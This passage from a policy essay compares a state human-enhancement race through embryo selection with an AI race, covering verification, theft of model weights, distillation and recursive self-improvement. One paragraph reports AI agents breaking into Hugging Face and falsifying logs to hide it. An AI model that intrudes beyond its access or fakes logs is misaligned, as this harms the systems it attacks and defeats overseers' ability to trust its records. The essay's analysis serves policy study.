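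A larger pool of talent also adds less to progress than its size suggests. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that American research effort had grown about 23-fold since the 1930s without a matching rise in productivity growth. Once half of the workforce came from cohorts with 18% more people with IQs above 145, the country would have about 9% more such people. Research effort in Bloom's data grew by that much in little more than two years, on average. Exceptional people may matter more than their numbers imply, but a country could get much the same increase by hiring more researchers.

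Output also depends on a country's institutions. North and South Korea began with much the same population and culture, and the South is now more than twenty times as rich per person. No plausible programme of embryo selection could make up for institutions as bad as the North's. Workers also need equipment. In the standard economic model, where labour earns about two thirds of national income, making every worker 1% more productive raises output by only about 0.67% at first. Output rises by the full 1% only after firms have invested in more machines and buildings. Enhanced scientists would similarly need more laboratories and, increasingly, computers.

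### Cheaper ways to raise intelligence

Some countries have already raised the intelligence of whole generations without genetic changes. Iodine deficiency in pregnancy damages the developing brain, and adding iodine to salt prevents this for a few cents per person a year. *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil, 2017) used the records of Second World War recruits to study Americans born around 1924, when iodised salt went on sale. The army sent men with higher test scores to its air force, and among those born after iodisation, it sent many more from regions where iodine had been scarce. The paper estimated a gain of about 15 IQ points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Averaged over everyone, the gain is roughly 4 points, about eight times what the programme with 10% uptake and a 5-point gain would add to a cohort's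 average.

Lead lowered IQ by a similar amount. *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben, 2022) estimated that exposure, largely from leaded petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, and by nearly 6 points for those born in the late 1960s. Removing lead from petrol therefore probably raised the IQ of later generations more than ordinary embryo selection could, and it reached every child without requiring IVF.

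If embryo selection cost $15,000 per birth, using it for 400,000 births a year would cost $6 billion. A poor country with iodine deficiency or heavy lead exposure would raise intelligence far more by spending a small part of that on iodized salt and removing lead.

The leading powers have less left to gain in this way. The United States and China both have iodised salt and unleaded petrol, although old pipes, paint and industrial pollution still expose some children to lead. Average IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, probably in part because of better nutrition and schooling. At that rate, scores rise by half a point, the gain from selecting 10% of births, in less than two years. Psychologists dispute how much of the rise was real ability. No government is known to have considered attacking another over its rising scores.

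## What rival governments could see and verify

A government that overestimated a rival's enhancement programme might start a race or a war over two or three IQ points, while one that underestimated it might lose its lead in research before it noticed. People who hope an enhancement race would be calmer than an AI race assume that rivals could avoid both mistakes, because clinics and children are easier to observe than computer code. We can test this assumption by asking, for each technology, whether outsiders could tell that a programme exists, how big it is, what it is for and how well it works.

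### What a large enhancement programme would reveal

A government could not hide the size of a programme that covered 10% of four million births a year, because it would need about four times as many IVF births as American clinics now produce. It would have to build clinics and spend years training embryologists. Many countries also publish IVF statistics, so a sudden jump would be obvious. Stopping publication would look suspicious, though governments also do this for ordinary reasons. In April 2025, for example, the American health department laid off the team that compiled its IVF figures.

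Equipment purchases are weaker evidence, because cattle breeders use many of the same incubators and microscopes, and hospitals use the same DNA-reading machines to diagnose cancer. China also makes its own DNA-reading machines, so a foreign government could not tell how many it has by counting imports.

A genetic database might reveal more about a programme's purpose. A government would attract attention if it began linking blood samples to school exam results to improve its polygenic score for intelligence. But it could also use data that others have collected. UK Biobank, a British research project, holds DNA from half a million volunteers, many of whom took a short reasoning test. It shares this data with approved researchers. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that an American start-up, Heliospect, had used the data to develop a service that ranked embryos by predicted IQ. The details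 came from undercover recordings, because an application for health data does not have to mention embryos.

School results would arrive late and be hard to interpret. A programme that gave 10% of children 5 extra IQ points would raise a country's average on PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, by about 3 points, which is roughly the sampling error in that average. Average mathematics scores in rich countries fell by about 15 points between 2018 and 2022, so ordinary changes in schooling could easily hide the effect. A large programme of iterated selection would be easier to notice among the best pupils, though the government could keep those pupils out of international competitions.

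### Telling selection for intelligence from selection for health

Even an inspector inside the clinic might not learn that the programme was selecting embryos for intelligence, because screening for disease uses the same DNA readings. The clinic could send the readings to a government office and get back a ranked list of embryos, so the doctor would not need to know how the office ranked them. The parents might believe they were taking part in a health programme.

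In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how arms control for technologies with both civilian and military uses is affected by how easily outsiders can tell the uses apart and how closely the technology is tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need more intrusive access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is closely tied to other activities. Both problems apply to embryo selection, because selecting for intelligence looks like ordinary medicine and involves private medical records.

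Enhanced children would also be hard to identify. Metzl points out that border officials could not recognise an enhanced person without a genetic baseline, a record of the person's genome before anyone changed it. Few people would have one. Comparing a genome with its baseline would expose some edited children, but it would find nothing in a child who was selected as an embryo, because nobody changed that child's genome.

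A group of selected children might still give the programme away. Without selection, children's polygenic scores are on average equal to the mean of their parents' scores, and chance puts each child somewhat above or below it. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above, measured by the usual spread among siblings. One such child proves nothing, since about one unselected child in sixteen scores at least that high. But chance largely cancels out in a group. If 10% of a country's children came from the best of ten embryos, the average child would be 0.154 standard deviations above expectation. The number of families needed for that shift to be three times the sampling error is

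(3/0.154)² ≈ 380

About 400 randomly chosen families would therefore be enough. Their DNA might also show what the government was selecting for, because selection against diabetes should change the diabetes score much more than the intelligence score. This check is inferred from how polygenic scores work, and it assumes that the inspectors have a score like the one the government used. If the inspectors' score correlated with the government's at only 0.5, they would need about 1,500 families.

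Obtaining the samples would be harder than analysing them. China restricts the export of its citizens' genetic data, and since April 2025 the United States has restricted transfers of genomic data on more than 100 Americans to China and several other countries. The test would also miss a small programme. If only 1,000 of four million children were selected, detecting the programme would require a sample larger than the whole cohort.

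### Two cases of concealment

He Jiankui used a small team and forged documents to hide his gene-editing experiment. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV. Chinese rules barred men with HIV from fertility treatment, so he arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of the volunteers. Chinese investigators later found that he had also faked an ethics approval.

Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans to create gene-edited babies. Craig Mello, a Nobel prizewinner who advised He's company, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and objected privately. The public found out that November, after the twins were born, when Antonio Regalado, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, discovered He's entry in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. The secret came out largely because He wanted recognition. He was preparing to announce the trial and had registered it himself,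 which a military programme would have no reason to do.

East Germany kept a much larger secret for longer. From 1974 the doping of its athletes followed a state plan. Over the years, doctors and coaches gave hormones to thousands of them, including many teenagers who thought the pills were vitamins. After the shot-putter Ilona Slupianek failed a drug test in 1977, officials had a laboratory at Kreischa test athletes before they travelled, so that they could keep those likely to fail at home.

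Other countries could see the results of East Germany's doping programme. At the 1976 Olympics, the country of about 17 million people won 40 gold medals, six more than the United States, and its women won 11 of the 13 swimming events. The American swimmer Shirley Babashoff said publicly that she suspected drugs, and reporters called her a bad loser. Athletes who fled to the West brought some evidence, but detailed proof came only after the Berlin Wall fell. The biologist Werner Franke and the former athlete Brigitte Berendonk then found secret scientific reports on the programme, and Berendonk published the findings in 1991.

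East Germany's doping programme is the closer comparison for a state enhancement programme, because it shows that a dictatorship can hide the cause of a success the whole world is watching. Rivals might similarly attribute an enhanced generation's results to good schools. But an enhancement programme would have to stay secret for more than twenty years, whereas East Germany needed its secret to last only until the next Olympics. Over two decades, staff could defect and parents might compare their children.

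A small clinic would be easy to hide. *China's embrace of embryo selection raises thorny questions* (Cyranoski, 2017) reported that one fertility hospital in Changsha carried out 41,000 IVF procedures in 2016. The few thousand procedures needed for 1,000 births could go unnoticed at a hospital that size.

The benefit of those births would depend on the method. With ordinary selection and a gain of 5 IQ points, 1,000 births would yield two or three extra people with an IQ above 145. If the government chose highly intelligent parents, it might get about ten extra people above that level. Gains this small would hardly justify hiding the births.

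But if iterated selection raised IQ by 50 points, about 250 of the 1,000 children would have an IQ above 160. A country with four million births a year would otherwise produce about 130 such people in each cohort. A secret programme could therefore almost triple the number of people at that level without measurably changing the national average. Rivals would see mostly the weak programmes, because the most dangerous one could be small enough to hide. This seriously weakens the claim that they would see an enhancement race coming.

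### What outsiders can see of AI

The largest AI projects are also hard to hide. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses satellite images and building permits to estimate how much power each site can draw. If a chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 chips. An analyst can then calculate the most computing the site could have done in a given month.

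But a data center's chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run military software, and the building looks the same from above in each case. A site's capacity is also an unreliable guide to how good its models are. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Two years of secret improvements at that rate would be three halvings, so a developer could reach a given level with an eighth of the computing its rivals thought necessary.

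Rivals can test a model the day a company releases it, but not one that the company uses only internally, perhaps to help build its successor. Outsiders may learn what such systems can do only when something goes wrong. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and a foreign government could hardly have known sooner.

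Rival governments could see the large facilities used for either technology but not what they are for, so enhancement is not much more visible than AI. In one respect AI is easier to observe, because anyone can measure a released model at once, whereas even the government that enhanced a child must wait years to learn how well it worked. This shared ignorance could be useful, because a government cannot hide proof of success that it does not yet have, though it may be hiding a promising forecast.

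### Proposals for checking an AI agreement

Researchers have designed ways to check what chips are doing without taking the owner's word for it. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that each chip occasionally save a record of the model it is training. The developer would keep enough information to account for every large training run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check that their records matched the declared runs. If a secret run used 5% of the chips, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of

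1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips, so Shavit also proposed tracking each chip from the factory. The most advanced chips come from very few manufacturers, so they are far easier to track than IVF equipment.

By 2025 the proposals had become more detailed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) described six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower protections. If one method failed, another might still detect cheating. But the paper also noted that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

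Diplomacy is much less advanced. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI talks in September as part of trade negotiations. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which quotes both announcements.

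In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first session, and the next was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. Ten days before that session, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

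Presidents Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in major military decisions. China's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The same day, Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

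None of this lets one state verify what another is doing. An incident channel carries only what a government knows and chooses to pass on. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow.

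International control of enhancement is even less developed. Metzl's proposed treaty would also need inspections, but no government is negotiating such a treaty, and few would see a reason to while the only method on sale raises intelligence so little.

### Inspections that expose the inspected

States usually fail to limit their weapons, even when a limit would save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may help an enemy attack it. If any inspection thorough enough to confirm compliance would also expose the state too much, the states keep arming.

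Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. They calculate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq shows why a state might fear inspectors. In the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days.

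A data centre presents the same difficulty. Counting the chips would reveal little that satellites had not shown, but checking what they were used for might expose the owner's algorithms, military projects and security weaknesses, including ways to steal a model. The building is also a valuable target, since an attack on its power supply or cooling could stop work that took billions of dollars to set up. Monitoring devices that report only whether a rule has been broken would reveal less, which is why much of the technical research focuses on them. Both states would still have to trust that the devices contained no hidden means of spying.

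Inspecting a fertility clinic would give away fewer military secrets than inspecting an AI facility. A clinic's equipment is cheap and widely available, and bombing one clinic would not stop a national programme. But inspectors could confirm the clinic's purpose only by examining DNA and treatment records, which might identify the families. A hostile government could then threaten the children or try to recruit them as adults. Many governments also fear that foreigners could use their citizens' DNA to design biological weapons, however remote the possibility. Inspectors could instead test unnamed samples inside the country and take away only the average scores, but they would need to choose the families themselves.

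Weak inspections are more useful against a slow programme, because the risk of exposure adds up over the years. If a 50% chance of being caught before the programme pays off is enough to deter a government from cheating, inspectors would need about a 29% chance each year of catching a two-year AI project, but only about a 3.4% chance each year of catching a twenty-year enhancement programme. States could therefore accept much less intrusive inspections for enhancement, even if the programmes were hard to see.

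The advantage is smaller if inspectors catch a cheating government late. A government that stopped in the nineteenth year would still have the enhanced children born until then, and no treaty could decently require it to give them up.

### Whether seeing more would calm rivals

The Cold War offers some evidence that information calms people. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs helped correct this belief, and by September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers, compared with hundreds in some earlier forecasts.

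The same information was bad news for the Soviet Union. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that the United States was well ahead. Soviet leaders now knew that the Americans were aware of their weakness, and some historians think this contributed to their decision to put missiles in Cuba the following year. The United States also kept building missiles after it learned it was ahead.

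Seeing a country's enhancement programme could likewise reassure its rivals or alarm them. If they saw that it was using ordinary embryo selection, and understood how little that achieves, they would have good reason to relax. But if they saw iterated selection working, they would find their fears confirmed and learn how long they had to act. They might also take more risks to catch up, as the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* did when they knew more about each other.

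Partial information may be the most dangerous. About 5% of Israeli babies come from IVF, one of the highest shares in the world, because the state funds treatment generously to help people have children. An enemy determined to find an enhancement programme could easily mistake this for one. Clinics are visible enough to arouse suspicion, but a government without such a programme would find it hard to prove that without handing over its citizens' DNA.

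## Whether a lead could be copied, taken or made permanent

A government that discovered a rival's enhancement programme would want to know whether it could catch up. The common claim that a rival can copy an AI model but not a generation of people combines three separate questions: whether the owner can make more of what it has, whether a rival can get hold of it, and whether being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead. Because an AI model is a file, both the company that owns it and a thief who steals it can copy it cheaply.

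### Making more of what a country has

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American lab will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

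These agents are not equivalent to 30,000 engineers. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it does most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. It does not yet work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. People can therefore become the bottleneck. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that this has already happened with code review at Anthropic.

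Suppose agents do nine tenths of the work 100 times faster, while people do the remaining tenth at their old pace. The whole job then takes

0.1 + 0.9/100 ≈ 0.11

of the time it used to take, so the company works only about nine times as fast. Anthropic has sketched a future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. For that to happen, people would have to do less than 1% of the work themselves.

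A government has no quick way to increase its number of enhanced adults. It can enhance more babies next year, but they will not start work for two decades. Enhanced people will also pass on some of the gain to their children. If the effects of genes add up, two parents whose genes give them 50 extra IQ points will have children with about 50 extra points on average, and one such parent with an ordinary partner will have children with about 25. The gain would therefore persist even if clinics stopped enhancing babies, but increasing the number of enhanced people through inheritance would take a generation each time.

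### How rivals could get an AI model

The most direct way to copy a lead in AI is to steal the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A spy could send out that much data in about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second, which many homes have. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the theft would take about three months, and someone would be more likely to notice.

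*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) described 38 ways to attack a model's weights and concluded that developers could not yet defend against the most capable states. Spreading a model does not always require a state's capabilities. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

A rival that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the chips that Anthropic used for its 30,000 agents, the rival could run about 3,000 agents on the same model.

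A rival can also send someone else's model a large number of questions and train its own model to produce similar answers. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to turn a small version of LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca, for less than $600. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models made this way copied the original's style much better than its knowledge.

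Imitating another company's model works better for a company that already has a strong model of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is right, the companies thought Claude's answers were valuable enough to justify considerable effort. But imitation alone is unlikely to produce a model better than the one being imitated.

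Some developers publish their models' weights. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that these open models were four months behind the best closed ones (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). A country that only downloaded free models would therefore be about four months behind, whereas a country without an enhanced cohort would need at least twenty years to raise one. The real AI gap may be larger, because companies use stronger models internally than the ones they release.

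Easy copying makes a permanent lead less likely because each improvement gives its owner an advantage only until rivals obtain it. The leader has to keep finding new improvements, while its rivals can save time by copying old ones. Easy copying should also make rivals less afraid of falling behind. But a leader that expects to lose its advantage within months has a reason to hide its best model, or to use it against a rival before the rival catches up.

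### Whether an AI lead would grow by itself

The argument that a lead in AI could become permanent is that AI can help build better AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reasoned that if machines went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably complete that change before the next one began it. A four-month lead would be ample for this. The leader might then gain a decisive strategic advantage and prevent anyone else from catching up. If the change took years, he expected several projects to remain close together.

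AI has begun to speed up its own development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier. METR had access to the company's internal data. Its range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

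Working twice as fast is not enough to make a lead permanent. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and doubles its pace. Over the next six months it makes twelve months' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, while its rival makes six. The gap is now ten months' worth. If the rival then learns to work equally fast, it can cover that distance in five months, so the lead in time has grown only from four months to five. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to keep finding new ways to speed up before its rival could copy the old ones.

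Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed details from METR's report partly because publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Such secrecy could lengthen a lead, though employees who know the methods can still move to another company.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, distinguishes ordinary feedback from *self-sustaining acceleration*. Feedback exists whenever a system's output helps to improve the system, as it does in most technologies. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. The paper uses simple models to derive the conditions for such an acceleration.

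METR found that AI speeds up AI research, but outside inputs are growing too, so the finding does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. The stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. At that rate it grows about elevenfold in two years. Testing whether AI could keep accelerating without this growth would require holding chips and staff constant, which no leading company wants to do. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect, or to rule out in advance. Rival governments could therefore act on very different beliefs about the same lead.

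So far, no AI company has kept the lead for long. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. That is good evidence against a lasting lead for one company, but weaker evidence about countries, because the leading companies have mostly been American. Most of it also comes from before AI did much of the research.

A compounding lead might also be bad for the country that held it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build its own successors could increase the risk of people losing control of it. A government that won the race this way might stay ahead of its rivals but be unable to control its own AI.

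### Being first and using the technology widely

*Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges the United States to pursue decisive technical superiority over China in AI. It argues that cooperation is unlikely and that near-equality would lead both countries to lower their standards. But its own examples give reason to doubt that such a lead would last. It describes America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union as very short-lived, and notes that less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield.

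The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that being first matters less than people suppose. Some technologies, such as electricity and computers, have uses throughout the economy, and Ding holds that the country that spreads them most widely among its industries gains the most from them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy with the help of machine tools that many industries could use. American colleges had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could install and adapt them. In the later twentieth century, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

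Ding's argument is strongest for economic power, which depends on what millions of firms do. It is weaker for military uses, since an army could benefit from a model that broke into enemy computers even if no factory had adopted it. AI may also spread faster than machine tools did, because capable agents could do some of the work of installing and adapting it. But a country that uses a slightly worse model everywhere could still be more powerful than one that keeps a better model in a few laboratories.

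### How enhancement methods would spread

IVF spread between countries in much less time than a generation takes to grow up. The first IVF baby was born in England in 1978, followed by the first in Australia in 1980, the United States in 1981 and mainland China in 1988. Doctors published their methods, trained foreign colleagues and treated patients from abroad. If iterated embryo selection took ten years to reach a rival country, the leading country would have ten birth years of enhanced children that the rival lacked.

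The polygenic score would be even easier to move. A score with a million variants takes up perhaps 20 megabytes, small enough to email, and researchers publish much of the data needed to build one. A rival could also send couples to a foreign clinic and study the embryos it recommended.

But a copied score may work badly in the country that copies it, because most of the data behind such scores comes from people of European ancestry. The link between a marker and the DNA that actually affects the trait varies between populations, so a marker that is reliable in Britain may be much less reliable in China or Nigeria.

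Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities*, averaged results for 17 traits. Compared with people of European ancestry, scores explained about 37% less of the variation in people of South Asian ancestry, 50% less in people of East Asian ancestry and 78% less in people of African ancestry. The gain from choosing among embryos depends on the square root of the variation explained. With a 50% loss, it falls to

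√0.5 ≈ 71%

of what it would otherwise have been, and with a 78% loss it falls to about 47%. If selecting the best of ten embryos added 2.4 IQ points in Britain, the same score might add about 1.7 points in China. This is only a rough guide, because none of those 17 traits was intelligence and accuracy between siblings may fall by a different amount.

A large country could solve the problem by collecting its own data. Chen, Kim and colleagues studied about 176,000 people in Taiwan and South Korea for *Shared genetic architectures of educational attainment in East Asian and European populations* (2024). They found a genetic correlation of 0.87 between East Asians and Europeans for years of education, where 1 would mean the same variants had the same relative effects. Most of what researchers learned in Europe should therefore be useful in East Asia once they find better markers. Ancestry would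 delay a rival such as China by some years, but it could be a serious obstacle for a small country with little data of its own.

The first countries to use the methods might also influence the rules for their use. CNAS says the United States and China have first-mover advantages in shaping norms for genetic technologies, and fears a race to the bottom if the two do not coordinate. A leader that persuaded other countries to accept its rules could keep some influence after they learned its methods.

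### People who leave

A rival that cannot copy enhanced adults might persuade them to move. In 2010, the mostly rich countries of the OECD had about 28 million highly skilled migrants, nearly 130% more than in 1990 (Kerr, Kerr and colleagues, 2016, *Global Talent Flows*).

The most able people can be especially likely to emigrate. Choudhury, Ganguli and Gaulé (2023), in *Top Talent, Elite Colleges, and Migration*, followed the 1,000 highest scorers in the 2010 entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They found that 36% had moved abroad, including 62% of the top 100 and nine of the top ten.

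If a state raised 25,000 people a year with an IQ above 145 and they emigrated at the rate of India's top 1,000, it would lose 9,000 of each year's group. A country with good salaries and laboratories would probably lose far fewer. The United States would be more likely to attract another country's enhanced people than to lose its own, which gives it an advantage unrelated to genetics in an enhancement race.

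The receiving country can gain more than the migrants' own work. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) studied chemists who fled to the United States from Nazi Germany. After 1933, American inventors' patents rose by about 31% in the émigrés' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists. Much of the increase came from Americans new to those fields, so the émigrés seem to have drawn other people into their research.

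A country whose model weights are stolen still has them, but it loses the work of an enhanced scientist who emigrates. If the scientist moves to a rival, the gap between the two countries can change by twice the value of that work, so even a small number of departures could matter. A government might respond by banning its enhanced citizens from travelling. East Germany lost about 2.7 million people between 1949 and 1961 and then built the Berlin Wall. The wall kept most people in, but scientists who cannot travel learn less from colleagues abroad, and unhappy ones may do worse work.

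Emigration also gives a worried rival an alternative to war. It could spend the twenty-year wait improving its universities and immigration laws, and then compete for the other country's graduates. This would be much cheaper than fighting, but it would not help a country where few people wanted to live.

### Cell lines that could be stolen

Iterated selection, as Bostrom describes it, is an important exception to the rule that enhancement is hard to copy. The final round would produce *cell lines*, populations of stem cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. Technicians could freeze some of the cells, thaw them years later, and turn them into eggs and sperm for a very large number of embryos. If the cells doubled every two days, one cell could become about a billion in two months. The limit on the number of children would be the number of women willing to carry them, rather than the supply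 of cells.

A rival could steal the whole result of the programme by taking a few small vials of stem cells. It would not need to know which genetic variants the leader had favoured or how the leader had carried out the selection, but its clinics would need to know how to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm. If a spy took the cells two years after the leader's first births, and the clinics needed another year to prepare, the rival's first children would be less than four years younger than the leader's, allowing for a nine-month pregnancy.

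Cell lines travel easily. In 1951 a hospital in Baltimore took cancer cells from a patient named Henrietta Lacks, and researchers around the world still grow their descendants, called HeLa cells. In the early 1970s American scientists examined cell cultures from the Soviet Union that were supposed to have come from Soviet patients, and found that they were HeLa cells. HeLa had accidentally contaminated cultures on both sides of the Cold War.

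A government could guard its vials more closely than those laboratories guarded theirs, but enhanced people would carry the same kind of asset in their bodies. Once clinics can reliably turn blood cells into eggs and sperm, fresh blood samples from two enhanced adults could give a rival the starting material for thousands of embryos. The rival could get those samples from a few emigrants or a dishonest nurse. This is an inference from the technology, but it suggests that a monopoly on iterated selection would be hard to keep for more than one generation.

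Stealing the cells would remove the leader's technical advantage, but the rival would still have to find people to raise the children, wait for them to grow up, and accept the risk that the cells had a hidden fault.

### Later children with better enhancements

The first enhanced cohort might also become outdated. Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's child*, compares children conceived in 2030, 2035 and 2040. If the technology keeps improving, each group will have better enhancements than the one before, and nobody can update the older groups' genes. In *Enhancement and obsolescence*, he imagines people having only two or three years at the top of their society, in their early twenties, before younger people outdo them.

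Sparrow's argument depends on rapid progress. He assumes that enhancement improves at about the pace of consumer electronics, so that a method looks clumsy after five years and badly out of date after ten. He accepts that people might be content to be overtaken as slowly as they are now if significant improvements take decades. He is sceptical of claims that technology advances exponentially, and assumes fast progress mainly because enthusiasts for enhancement rely on it. *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, in Bioethics Today, notes that other writers dispute the assumption. *Could Genetic Enhancement Really Lead to Obsolescence?* (Zuk, Kostick and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2019) treats it as a supposition Sparrow makes for the sake of argument.

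Ordinary embryo selection has improved more slowly than that. If scores are half as accurate at comparing siblings, choosing the best of ten embryos would have gained about 1.7 IQ points with the score that Karavani and colleagues used in 2019, and about 2.8 with Lin and Plomin's in 2025. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different people, but with an improvement of about one point in six years, a ten-year-old would be only slightly behind a newly selected child.

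The arrival of iterated selection would be much more abrupt. A country might spend twenty years selecting hundreds of thousands of children for two or three extra points each, and then see its rival produce children who gain 50. A latecomer that skipped ordinary selection would have lost very little, which is a good reason for a government not to hurry into the methods now on sale.

Sparrow writes about individuals, and a country's position is different because it can use each new method on its next babies. Suppose one country starts enhancing children in 2030 and its rival in 2040, and everyone starts work at 22. By the end of 2070 the leader has 19 enhanced cohorts at work and the rival has nine. Suppose also that a method used in 2030 adds 5 IQ points per child and either stays the same or improves by half a point a year, and that both countries always use the best method available. The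 table gives the total of extra IQ points in the rival's workforce as a share of the leader's:

| | Rival enhances the same number each year | Rival enhances twice as many each year |
|---|---|---|
| Method stays the same | 47% | 95% |
| Method improves | 60% | 120% |

Better methods narrow the gap because a larger share of the rival's workers have the newer enhancements. But the leader's youngest workers have them too, so in this example the rival overtakes only when it also enhances more children. Ding did not write about enhancement, but his argument about adoption therefore seems to apply to it. A country where many parents accept the technology could overtake one that invented it but uses it on few children.

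### Whether an enhancement lead would compound

Enhanced people could work on enhancement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". A participant in *SRG 4* rewrote the argument with people in place of machines, so that an "ultraintelligent person" improves the next generation, which improves the one after that. Another participant objected that even a person far more intelligent than anyone alive would not have time to become an expert in every field. A third pointed out that making a greater intelligence may take resources that intelligence cannot supply.

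Economists' test for whether AI progress will compound also applies to enhancement: each improvement must speed up research by more than the next one has become harder to find. Ordinary selection looks very unlikely to pass. In the earlier example, a country had about 9% more people with an IQ above 145 once half its workforce came from the enhanced cohorts. If that made genetic research 9% faster, 25 years of work would produce a little over 27 years of progress. Rivals could make up most of that difference by reading the published results.

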